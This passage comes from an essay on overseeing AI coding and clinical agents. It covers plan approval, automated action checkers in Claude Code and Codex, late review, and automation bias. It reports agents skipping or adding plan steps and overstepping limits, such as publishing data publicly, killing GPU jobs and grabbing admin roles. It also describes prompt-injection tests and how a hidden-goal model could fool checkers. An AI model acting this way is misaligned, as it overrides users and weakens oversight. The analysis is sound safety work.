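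The researchers scored compliance with three fractions: the share of planned phases that occurred, the share that occurred in the right order, and a measure that falls below 1 when the agent adds phases of its own. The overall score is the cube root of their product. If an agent finds the code, patches it and stops, it scores 0.5, 0.5 and 1, or 0.63 overall.

Three of the four models tended to skip reproducing the bug. When the researchers deleted that phase from the plan, two models sometimes carried it out anyway, so an approver who removes a step can't be sure that the agent will omit it. Some departures from the plan were harmless or even useful. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction on easy bugs, and agents fixed some bugs only without the plan, because a faulty reproduction test had kept them from making progress. But agents generally did worse with a plan that lacked a phase than with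 no plan. This fits He and colleagues' finding that human editing can make a good plan worse.

Those models are now dated, but newer ones also depart from plans. Felder and colleagues had current versions of Claude and GPT carry out plans that developers had approved, and traced 51 specific requests that the developers had put into those plans. The agents failed to carry out seven of the 18 requests in ordinary plans, mostly for tests or final checks, and two of the 33 in the new tool's plans. One agent used a method that its plan had explicitly ruled out. Every finished program still passed the researchers' tests of the required features, so those tests alone would not have revealed the departures.

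An agent can also follow the plan and still do harm. A high-level plan may leave out the specific values that later commands will act on, so the person approving it can't check them. Suppose a developer approves a plan to delete duplicate customer records, matched by email address. If the command treats a blank as an address, it will match all the customers who never gave one and delete all but one of their records. The plan was reasonable, and the developer couldn't have found the problem by reading it more carefully.

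He and colleagues' experiment suggests that such errors can be common. In 717 runs with a top-rated plan, the agent produced 235 wrong results. Nearly half of those, or about one run in six, involved a wrong argument. Most of the failures came from the trip to Japan, where the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't fit the request, so the rate could be much lower on other tasks. On the Japan task, checking the actions was what helped.

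### Asking again when the plan changes

Supporters of plan approval usually reply that it covers only the plan as written, and that the agent must ask again before departing from it. Felder and colleagues recommend seeking approval again whenever the scope, assumptions or supporting evidence changes. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) proposes previewing the plan and then confirming any later step that is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope. Aircrew follow a similar rule when they find that a target no longer matches the plan.

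Approving a plan in advance works only if the plan sets limits that software can check. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a laboratory agent that asks for approval once, before a series of experiments. The request lists the samples the agent may use, the objective, the method and a limit on injections into the instrument. The agent can't submit anything until a person approves the request. After that, it works without asking again, while software checks each submission against the approved terms.

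The same approach would help with the customer database. If the developer approves at most 300 deletions from one table, software can stop a command that would delete 4,000, even though nobody foresaw the problem with blank addresses, but it would not stop one that deletes the wrong 200. A plan to "make the checkout page clearer" contains no limit to check, so someone or something has to judge whether the agent has strayed. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) uses a language model to read the record of a run and score how well the agent followed the plan. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether such monitors can find important choices that the agent never brought to the user's attention, including departures from instructions. If a monitor finds these choices only after the run has finished, it is too late to ask the user for renewed approval.

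The rule for asking again also has to exclude trivial changes. Under a fifty-command plan, the developer approves about one command in addition to the plan if 2 percent of commands trigger a new request, but fifteen if 30 percent do, which loses much of the benefit of approving early. Keeping agents closer to the plan would reduce the interruptions. When Liu and colleagues repeated the plan to the agents every five steps, all four models fixed more bugs, although only one followed the plan noticeably better.

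## The case for automated checks, with people deciding the exceptions

An agent that must ask again whenever it departs from its plan can still interrupt someone many times a day. Under the third view, people set the limits in advance, and an automated check makes most of those decisions and passes the rest to a person. Standing orders in hospitals and the US military's optional vetting of targets already work similarly without AI. With AI agents, the check is often a second language model, which can assess actions that nobody thought to list but can also make mistakes about them.

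Anthropic has adopted this approach for everyday programming. In August 2026 it made automated checking, which it calls auto mode, the default for new sessions of its coding agent on individual and team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The current version extends that default to every plan, for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. (Organizations that use the company's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, still start in manual mode.)

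Under a related scheme, graduated autonomy, an organization starts by requiring many approvals and drops some once the agent's record shows that it is reliable, while still matching oversight to the risk and reversibility of each action. The report of an international AI safety meeting that Singapore hosted in May 2026 supports this scheme.

The record has to be long to justify this. If an agent has carried out 300 actions without a harmful one, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 consecutive harmless actions. Someone must also have examined those actions well enough to know they were harmless. A new version of the model may not behave like the one that produced the record.

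### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes the fixed sequence that Claude Code follows for each action. Claude Code first applies any rules that the user or employer has written, which can deny an action, allow it or require a prompt for approval. Anthropic notes that the program enforces these rules, rather than the model, so the agent can't override them. Auto mode suspends rules that would allow almost anything, such as one permitting every Python command, because those commands would otherwise skip the check.

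Next, the program lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project folder, where developers can usually reverse a bad edit. Nearly all other actions go to a classifier, by default a separate model, Claude Sonnet 5. When Claude Code sends the request itself, the classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's commands and the project's standing instructions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands.

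Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the reasons for leaving these out. The agent's arguments and hostile text in files or web pages can't lead the classifier to a bad decision if it never receives them. A separate scan looks for hostile text and warns the agent about it. The drawback is that the classifier has less information. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

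The classifier then applies four kinds of rules in order, according to Anthropic's configuration guide. Hard denials come first and soft denials second. A listed exception can override a soft denial, and so can a user request that explicitly names the dangerous action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorizes a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work, but "clean up the repo" does not.

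A hard denial is a block that the user can't lift by giving permission in the conversation. The built-in example covers sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organizations can add their own hard denials. But the classifier can only block an action it detects. A deny rule in the first step is firmer because the program matches the text of the command, although the rule can miss a command written in an unexpected form.

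An instruction such as "wait until I review" also counts as a reason to block an action. That might have helped Jason Lemkin, whose freeze on the Replit agent existed only in the conversation. But Claude Code can lose the instruction when it condenses a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule when a block must be guaranteed.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action they were asked about. If nobody is available to ask, the action doesn't run and the agent continues with other work, whereas an earlier version ended the whole run.

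### How Codex Auto-review differs

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies first on a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files the agent can change and whether it can reach the network. The agent needs no approval for routine work inside the sandbox. To act outside it, the agent must request approval, and under Auto-review a second agent reviews the request in place of a person.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. The agent took 9,280 of them within the sandbox and sent the other 720 to an automated reviewer, which approved 713. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue four times and stopped to ask a person three times, so a person had three decisions to make instead of 720.

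The table compares the current auto mode with Codex as OpenAI's *Auto-review* described it in May 2026.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What the checker judges | Actions that written rules and the built-in safe list don't settle | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary |
| What it receives | User's messages, agent's commands, project instructions | User's messages, agent's visible updates, commands and their results |
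| What triggers a stop | 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | 3 refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
| What happens then | Claude Code asks a person | Codex ends the current turn |
| How a user overrides a refusal | By naming the exact action, unless a hard denial applies | By approving one retry, which the reviewer can still refuse |

The difference in evidence could matter for the customer database with blank email addresses. Auto mode's classifier would receive the deletion command but not a count of the matching records. Codex's reviewer would get a count if the agent had run one, and it can also run read-only checks itself, although OpenAI says it rarely does. However, hostile text in a command's results can also reach the reviewer.

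Codex has changed since then, so test results from the spring and summer may not describe the current reviewer. In August it gained a command-line option that turns on Auto-review without a change to the settings file (Vaughan, *Codex CLI v0.147.0*, 2026). By November 18 it had reached version 0.169.1 (Releasebot, *Codex Updates & Release Notes*, 2026).

### How much the checkers catch

Anthropic's early tests used a two-stage classifier that ran on an older model, Sonnet 4.6. A fast filter that leaned towards blocking judged each action, and the model then reasoned through whatever the filter had flagged. The second stage cut wrongful rejections from 8.5 percent to 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees. But it also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6 percent to 17 percent in a set of 52 real cases where Claude had overstepped its instructions.

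In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it might have taken a request to clean up a code change as permission for a force-push the user hadn't mentioned. The 52 cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample leaves out any harmful actions that nobody noticed.

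If these rates held for the earlier example of 1,000 requests, two of them harmful, the classifier would stop 1.7 harmful requests on average and wrongly block about four harmless ones. The human approver in that example stopped one harmful request and took nearly 17 hours to review them all. About seven in ten of the classifier's blocks would still be mistakes, which is a good reason to let the agent try another route before calling a person.

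Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had worked, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then retested with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 percent to 7 percent. The result on the unseen attacks is better evidence, because the combined figure includes attacks that Anthropic had studied.

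Apollo designed its attacks to get past the classifier, so 7 percent is not the miss rate in ordinary use. It still shows why the limit on repeated blocks matters. If each attempt had an independent 7 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 20 percent in three attempts and 77 percent in twenty. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, so these figures are only a rough guide.

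A separate test covered prompt injection, in which text planted in a web page or file is meant to redirect an agent. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on July 17, 2026, with 72 scenarios run ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review, 42 attempts (5.83 percent) succeeded.

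These results are better evidence about the models than about the checkers. With permission checks off, attacks on the Claude models succeeded an average of 0.09 percent of the time, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. Attacks on Codex without restrictions succeeded 19.03 percent of the time. With Auto-review, that rate was about 70 percent lower, though some of the reduction may come from the sandbox.

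The comparison has other limits. The testers developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and they used their own browser connection, which left out safeguards built into each company's browser tools. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

In OpenAI's own tests on synthetic cases, Trębacz and colleagues found that Auto-review refused 90.3 percent of actions that went beyond the user's wishes and 99.3 percent of those caused by the main kinds of prompt injection. The second figure falls to 90.2 percent if it includes destructive deletions and data tampering, although the researchers often agreed that the missed cases were not serious enough to block.

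Anthropic also describes three incidents that auto mode stopped inside the company:

- An upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- During a long session, Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 computing units and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs.
- A user asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude reached for a role with full administrative control.

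The first incident shows why a check at authorization can be useful even after someone has approved the plan. A person who approved the upload would have had no reason to expect the agent to use the public site, because the agent chose it only after the upload failed. Anthropic picked the three incidents, so they can't show how often auto mode stops or misses serious harm. Anthropic also reports that auto mode did better than manual approval in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers and in a comparison of real sessions.

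### What other agents rely on

Most agents still depend on people to set limits or approve actions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 59 academic papers and 21 production agent systems as of April 2026. Sixteen of the systems let users restrict what the agent can access, fifteen ask for approval during the run, and fourteen let users write rules. Many do more than one of these. It found no system that used a model to judge whether an action matched the user's intent, although five of the papers proposed it.

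That zero is out of date, since auto mode and Auto-review both make this kind of judgment. Wang and colleagues took it as evidence that companies found human decisions more reliable. Their argument is weaker now that two large developers have automated such decisions, and adoption doesn't measure how many errors a safeguard catches. Both developers still use the older methods as well. Claude Code applies written rules before its classifier, and OpenAI combines Auto-review with sandboxing and monitoring for its own long-running agents.

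### Objections and replies

One objection is that the agent and its checker may miss the same problems. Wang and colleagues call this a circular dependency, because an attack that manipulates one language model may also work on the model guarding it. Vaughan (2026) notes that Codex's reviewer belongs to the same model family as the agent, and cites data on GitHub code reviews in which AI reviewers left fewer comments on code from their own company's product. These data are weak evidence about approval gates, because fewer comments might mean fewer problems, and reviewing code is a different task from deciding whether a command should run.

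Developers reply that the checker has a different job and different information. The agent has to finish the task, while the checker only has to decide whether one action is acceptable. Anthropic's 17 percent miss rate also reflects some of the shared blind spots, because Claude produced the dangerous actions in that test. The reply is less convincing for a model that deliberately hides its aims. Trębacz and colleagues warn that such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox, which Auto-review does not check.

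A second difficulty is that nobody can write a rule for every error. Anthropic acknowledges that a narrow rule allowing a test command can also let through a destructive option its author didn't foresee. Users can close this gap by sending every shell command to the classifier, which adds some delay. The classifier handles unfamiliar commands better than fixed rules do because it assesses their likely effect, but it can't supply facts the user never stated. Wang and colleagues argue that better models won't solve this, since the missing information exists only in the user's head.

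An automated checker could learn some of what people would allow from their past decisions. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data they would let an AI assistant share in various situations. Their model predicted people's choices with 85.1 percent accuracy, or 94.4 percent on the cases where it was confident. A system could pass the other cases to the user. However, participants often allowed too much or too little, so a model that predicted their choices perfectly would repeat their mistakes.

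People may also lose the skill to decide the exceptions. In OpenAI's illustration, a person sees three requests out of 10,000 actions. Those three are probably harder than average, and the person may know little about what led up to them. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, and one engineer at the autonomous-driving company Nuro usually runs three or four sessions at once. Supporters can plausibly answer that clicking through routine prompts didn't build much skill either. But the published tests of auto mode and Auto-review only measure what the checker stops, so they don't show how well people decide the cases that reach them.

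The companies selling these agents also benefit from fewer interruptions. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at its business customers submit about 25 percent more code changes, though the most active developers may have been the first to adopt it. Anthropic also chose the standard of comparison. Willison's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* quotes Anthropic's Cat Wu as saying that the main risks are "far lower than the average human reviewer", which is a low standard if most people barely read the prompts. Anthropic's own engineers called the switch "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully.

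In the companies' defense, both published unflattering results, and Anthropic brought in outside testers. Also, some users would not have reviewed every command even without an automated checker. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python" to run without approval, which lets an agent do almost anything. An imperfect checker is clearly an improvement for those users.

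Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers rely on. Some customers go further. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each tool call by hand when working on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. By default, the classifier blocks production deployments unless the user has specifically asked for them. A team that wants a person to see every deployment needs a rule that forces a prompt. Without that rule, users have to recognize that a session is high-stakes and switch modes before the agent acts.

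## The case for human review after the action

Vorwerck reports that Kai Zhou, the Nuro engineer who runs several sessions at once, started a coding agent at 10 p.m. one night. It ran until 5 a.m. and left three pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a team must accept before they are added to the shared code. Zhou didn't have to stay up to approve commands, and could judge the work in the morning by reading the changes and running them.

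People who favor late review generalize from cases like this and think people judge results better than intentions. They would let agents go ahead wherever someone can undo a mistake, then have people inspect the outcome or a sample of outcomes. A plan to speed up a checkout page may sound sensible and still fail, but a reviewer can measure whether the finished page loads faster. The argument fits the overnight runs by Zhou's team well, because the team uses them for tasks with a measurable score.

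Some results are hard to judge on their own. After an agent deletes customer records in a database cleanup, the remaining list will seem normal even if the agent deleted the wrong ones, so the reviewer needs an earlier copy to compare it with.

### Before release or after the effect

A pull request arrives after the agent has done its work but before that work affects any customers, so rejecting it still prevents all of the harm. It works as an approval gate at authorization, except that the reviewer can test a finished product instead of reading a command. After the team releases the change, a reviewer can only limit the damage.

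Agents can often produce work that a person can hold back in the same way, such as an unsent email or a change to a copy of the database. When Claude reviews a colleague's pull request for Zhou, Zhou checks the message before it goes out. Whether people can give up that check and look only afterwards is a harder question.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026 Utah let an AI system from Nolla Health start prescribing for acne without a doctor's visit. Human review loosens in three stages, as Bruce reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, so most mistakes should be mild.

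The legal basis is Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). It lasts 12 months and binds the company to the safety protocol it proposed. It provides for outside auditors to validate the results and disclaims state endorsement of the technology.

Suppose, for illustration, that one prescription in 200 is wrong. The prescriptions for the first 100 patients would then contain an average of 0.5 errors, and the chance that they contain none would be 0.995^100, or about 61 percent. The table gives the same calculation for other rates, assuming one prescription per patient and a physician who recognizes every error.

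| True error rate | Expected errors in 100 patients | Chance of none in 100 | Expected errors in 500 patients | Chance of none in 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 5 | 0.6% | 25 | Almost zero |
| 1 in 200 | 0.5 | 61% | 2.5 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.5 | 61% |

So the first stage is likely to expose common faults but may miss rare ones. Even if 500 patients passed without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.6 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If the rate is 1 in 200, a physician who notices only half of the errors has a 78 percent chance of finding none among the first 100 patients. The physician may also miss errors that don't show in the record, such as one involving a symptom the patient never mentioned.

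The weekly sample is better suited to detecting a change in the error rate. If physicians check 20 prescriptions a week and 1 in 200 is wrong, they will see an error about once every ten weeks. If a software update raises the rate to 1 in 20, they have a 64 percent chance of seeing an error in the first week and an 87 percent chance within two weeks. But if the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a week, about 100 wrong ones will have gone out by the end of the second week.

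Utah's other pilots begin with larger numbers. Legion, whose AI handles prescription renewals, needs a physician to check its first 250 requests before they reach the pharmacy, with more than 98 percent agreement, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation*. Physicians then review the next 1,000 afterwards, and agreement has to exceed 99 percent. A system that is wrong once in 200 cases would have about a 97 percent chance of passing the second stage, if physicians disagreed with it only when it was wrong. That is no accident, since the threshold accepts up to nine disagreements in 1,000. (Agreement isn't the same as accuracy, because the physician and the AI can make the same mistake.)

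A third company, Doctronic, must have a physician verify its first 250 renewals in each drug class, after which reviewers sample about 10 percent, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Counting by drug class seems wise, because in a single pool of 250 renewals, a drug that makes up 2 percent of requests would appear only about five times.

### When output doubled and reviewers did not

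Software companies have more experience of what happens when machines produce more than people can check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

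The company's total rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests receiving | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
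| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

These percentages understate the growth in unreviewed code, because the total number of pull requests was growing too. Of every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, 11 had no human review. By the end, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 earlier ones, and about 99 of those 310 had no human review, a ninefold increase. The number with a written comment also rose, from 39 to about 65, so people were reviewing more than before, but a much smaller share of the work. A reviewer who approves without commenting may still have read the code carefully and found nothing to say.

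The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems right, but the decline doesn't show that quality held, because developers reverse a change only if they notice a problem and decide not to patch it. Bug fixes per developer rose an estimated 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. But some of those fixes may have repaired old bugs, and developers who had just merged AI-written code were no more likely than usual to work next on a fix rather than a new feature.

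A reversion rate can also fall while more bad changes get through. If 10 of 1,000 changes are bad enough to reverse, and AI adds 2,000 changes of which another 10 are that bad, the rate drops from 1 percent to 0.67 percent but the number of bad changes doubles. Much of the growth came in early 2026, so by April many of the changes were too recent for faults that are slow to appear, such as security holes, to have been found.

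More favorably, the automated reviewers may have caught as many serious bugs as people used to, or people may never have caught many. We can't tell from the reversion rate which explanation is right, and the answer matters a lot to a company deciding whether to hire more reviewers.

Review is also thin in other projects, though unevenly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in open-source AI projects, someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no trace of AI, and that the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 points lower. That gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, so a few prolific people probably account for it. For contributors who run fleets of agents, the rate was already only about 50 percent in early 2024, before such agents were in use, and it later fell below 30 percent.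 *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that across GitHub more broadly, most AI-generated pull requests received no review.

Reviewers don't always put their effort where it would help most. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that AI-assisted changes from people with little ownership of the code were approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members, although one would expect newcomers to need more checking.

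### What a late review can still do

Review after a harmful action can still prevent later harm. Suppose an AI issues 10,000 prescriptions a year and a fault makes one in 200 wrong, causing 50 errors. If a physician finds the fault after 2,000 prescriptions, the company can fix it and prevent about 40 errors in the remaining 8,000. Because correcting a widely used system helps everyone who uses it afterwards, it helps more people than correcting one careless doctor. This is the best argument for late review of machines in particular, but it holds only if the company finds the cause and not just the one bad case.

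The prospect of review can also make people more careful. This effect is unreliable with an AI agent, which may not change its behavior because of an upcoming audit unless its developer trains it on the findings. Deterrence works mainly on companies. Nolla's agreement forbids terms of service that limit the company's liability for harm caused by the AI's output. In the Doctronic pilot, the state receives monthly reports and can change or cancel the arrangement if the company misses its benchmarks, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). How much this deters a company depends on how likely reviewers are to find a problem, and the earlier arithmetic suggests that a rare fault could go undetected for a long time.

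Finally, reviews build a record of how often the system is wrong. If physicians check a random 2,000 prescriptions out of 20,000 and find 10 errors, the true rate probably lies between about 1 in 400 and 1 in 110, which is precise enough to help a regulator decide whether to loosen or tighten approval. Complaints can't supply this figure because many patients never complain. Physicians will also miss some errors, which makes the estimate too low unless someone measures those misses with seeded errors. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* says Utah expects companies in its pilots to publish at least their current phase and the dates they moved between phases. The number of cases reviewed and errors found would be more useful to outsiders.

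### Whether anyone can undo it

Review after the action doesn't help the person already harmed, so it can replace approval only where mistakes are easy to reverse. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, five of them mistakes, and reviewing each one beforehand takes ten minutes, or about 167 hours in total. If the reviewer would catch every mistake, acting first is better as long as the harm from each mistake, plus the work of finding and undoing it, is equivalent to less than about 33 hours of work. If the reviewer would catch only half, the limit doubles to about 67 hours. A clumsy sentence on a web page falls far below either limit, while a mistaken missile strike far exceeds both. The assessment after the strike at Minab could help only with future targets.

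Between those extremes, whether an action is reversible depends partly on preparation. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) advises teams to keep the means of recovery out of reach of whatever might fail, and describes a database incident in which the same failure could reach both the live data and the recovery data. A backup that the agent can delete is therefore a weak reason to skip approval.

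A safe backup can still be awkward to use. If an agent deletes customer records on Tuesday and someone notices on Friday, restoring Monday's copy brings the customers back but wipes out four days of new orders, unless the team merges the two by hand. Having the agent hide the records for 30 days before deleting them would be easier and would give a reviewer time to object. But hiding records can't reverse effects outside the database, such as an email from the agent telling 4,000 customers that their accounts had closed.

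### Slow discovery and long queues

Some harms appear only after the review has ended. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, warning that patients could remain on outdated treatment for months or years. The advocacy group Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) adds that a renewal can require judging whether the patient's condition has changed, whether a lab test is overdue or whether side effects have emerged. A physician who samples last month's renewals might spot an overdue test in the file, but the file won't show a side effect that nobody has asked about. The first 250 renewals could therefore all look fine even if some patients had side effects.

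The state replies that ordinary care is not very thorough either. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says that covering clinicians often approve renewals from a queue with limited review of recent tests or changes in health, though it concedes that national data are limited. This is a fair point against anyone who assumes that doctors examine every renewal closely, but it doesn't answer the board's worry about slow harms, because a check that misses them in ordinary care will probably miss them in the pilot too.

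A backlog delays the discovery of even obvious errors. If agents produce 100 results a day and reviewers can handle 80, after 30 working days 600 results are waiting and a new one waits seven and a half working days for review. By the time it is reviewed, the agents will have produced another 750 results, which may have the same flaw. If the team keeps its backups for only a week, an action that was reversible when the agent took it can no longer be undone when a reviewer sees it.

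The company that He and colleagues studied had this problem. Among merged pull requests with a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 114 hours at the peak, up from about 63 before the surge, and still took at least 73 or so in 2026. Times for all merged pull requests recovered sooner, but only because more changes were merged without a written human comment.

A team that can't review everything can use AI to choose what to review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 13 percent of the developers surveyed used AI to decide which pull requests deserved their attention, and 25 percent used it to decide which changes did. This is sensible if the AI can recognize risky work. But reviewers who read only what the AI selects won't learn how many errors it misses, so they should also review a random sample of the rest, soon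 enough to undo any errors they find.

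## Whether approvers notice a wrong recommendation

An approver, like a late reviewer, needs to recognize bad work on seeing it. This ability is easiest to study when people judge one case at a time and have time to examine it. Researchers show people machine advice, some of it deliberately wrong, and measure the catch rate, which is the share of wrong recommendations that people reject.

Approvers may miss wrong recommendations for reasons other than automation bias. A doctor may accept a wrong diagnosis because the machine suggested it, or because the case is hard and the doctor would have made the same mistake alone. Researchers need a comparison group without the advice to separate these two causes, and many of the experiments don't have one.

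### Two experiments from before 2025

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a finding looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI. The suggestion was wrong for 12 of the last 40 mammograms. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct grade 79.7 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

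Experience evidently helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves instead of using an AI, and they made 30 percent of the last 40 wrong, probably a higher error rate than a hospital would tolerate. Every image came with a suggestion, so there were no unaided readings for comparison, and some of the errors may have come from difficult images. The study also counted radiologists as mistaken if they rejected the wrong grade but chose another wrong one, although at an approval gate they would have caught the bad recommendation.

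In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule and repaired its faults. An automated aid diagnosed each fault for 42 of the students, while a comparison group of 14 worked without one. All the students had passed a test on identifying the faults, and the researchers warned those with the aid to check its diagnoses. After about two hours of correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students followed it. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

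The students had to click on each reading to see it, so the researchers could tell which ones they had looked at. Eleven of the 18 who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to prove it wrong. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while the students who caught the error slowed down. This suggests that organizations are wrong to treat a record of opened files as proof of examination.

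### Newer experiments with doctors and nurses

The highest catch rate comes from intensive care. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin and a researcher playing the nurse. The physicians examined six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw doses that supposedly came from an AI and said whether they would stop a machine from giving those doses automatically. An approver faces almost exactly the same question. The physicians said they would stop 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations, or 92 percent if we also count requests for a senior opinion.

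The physicians also stopped 29 percent of the safe recommendations. If one recommendation in 100 were unsafe, physicians who behaved this way would stop about 8 of the 10 unsafe ones in every 1,000, along with 287 safe ones. But it is hard to say which rejections of safe recommendations were mistakes, because nobody knows the ideal doses for sepsis and the physicians' own first choices varied widely.

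The errors in this experiment were fairly easy to catch. The researchers counted only extreme doses as unsafe, which they acknowledge may have inflated the catch rate. The physicians had no time limit, and they had already examined the patient and settled on a dose. Eye-tracking data, available for half of them, showed that they looked more at the AI's screen when its advice was unsafe but didn't look more at the patient's data. They seem to have recognized the problem by comparing the advice with what they already had in mind. When the nurse argued for an unsafe recommendation, only two of the 38 physicians gave in, both of them junior.

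Doctors did much worse at noticing wrong recommendations in a study of primary care diagnosis. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 spoken consultations between 13 Spanish family doctors and simulated patients, whose cases the researchers chose for their difficulty. In 140 of the consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. When its leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9 percent). In the other 120 consultations, the software produced suggestions but kept them hidden. The doctor's first diagnosis still matched a wrong leading suggestion in 19 of 47 cases (40.4 percent).

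The difference isn't statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a slight protective effect to an increase of 37 percentage points. Still, the doctors would probably have reached many of the same wrong conclusions without the advice. The assistant also improved their accuracy overall. After statistical adjustment, they included the correct diagnosis among their top three in about 75 percent of consultations with it and 62 percent without it. At least one of the study's authors is affiliated with the assistant's maker. An exploratory analysis suggests that the assistant helped most with the hardest cases and lowered accuracy by about 8 percentage points in the easiest quarter.

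Nurses may do no better. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) recruited 59 nurses and 9 physicians through an online panel for *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. They gave each participant 21 short written cases with an AI recommendation to accept or reject. Eleven of the recommendations were wrong. Participants accepted half of the wrong ones, although they trusted them less than the correct ones, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. They also rejected 16 percent of the correct ones. They may have rejected slightly fewer than half of the wrong ones, because the researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections.

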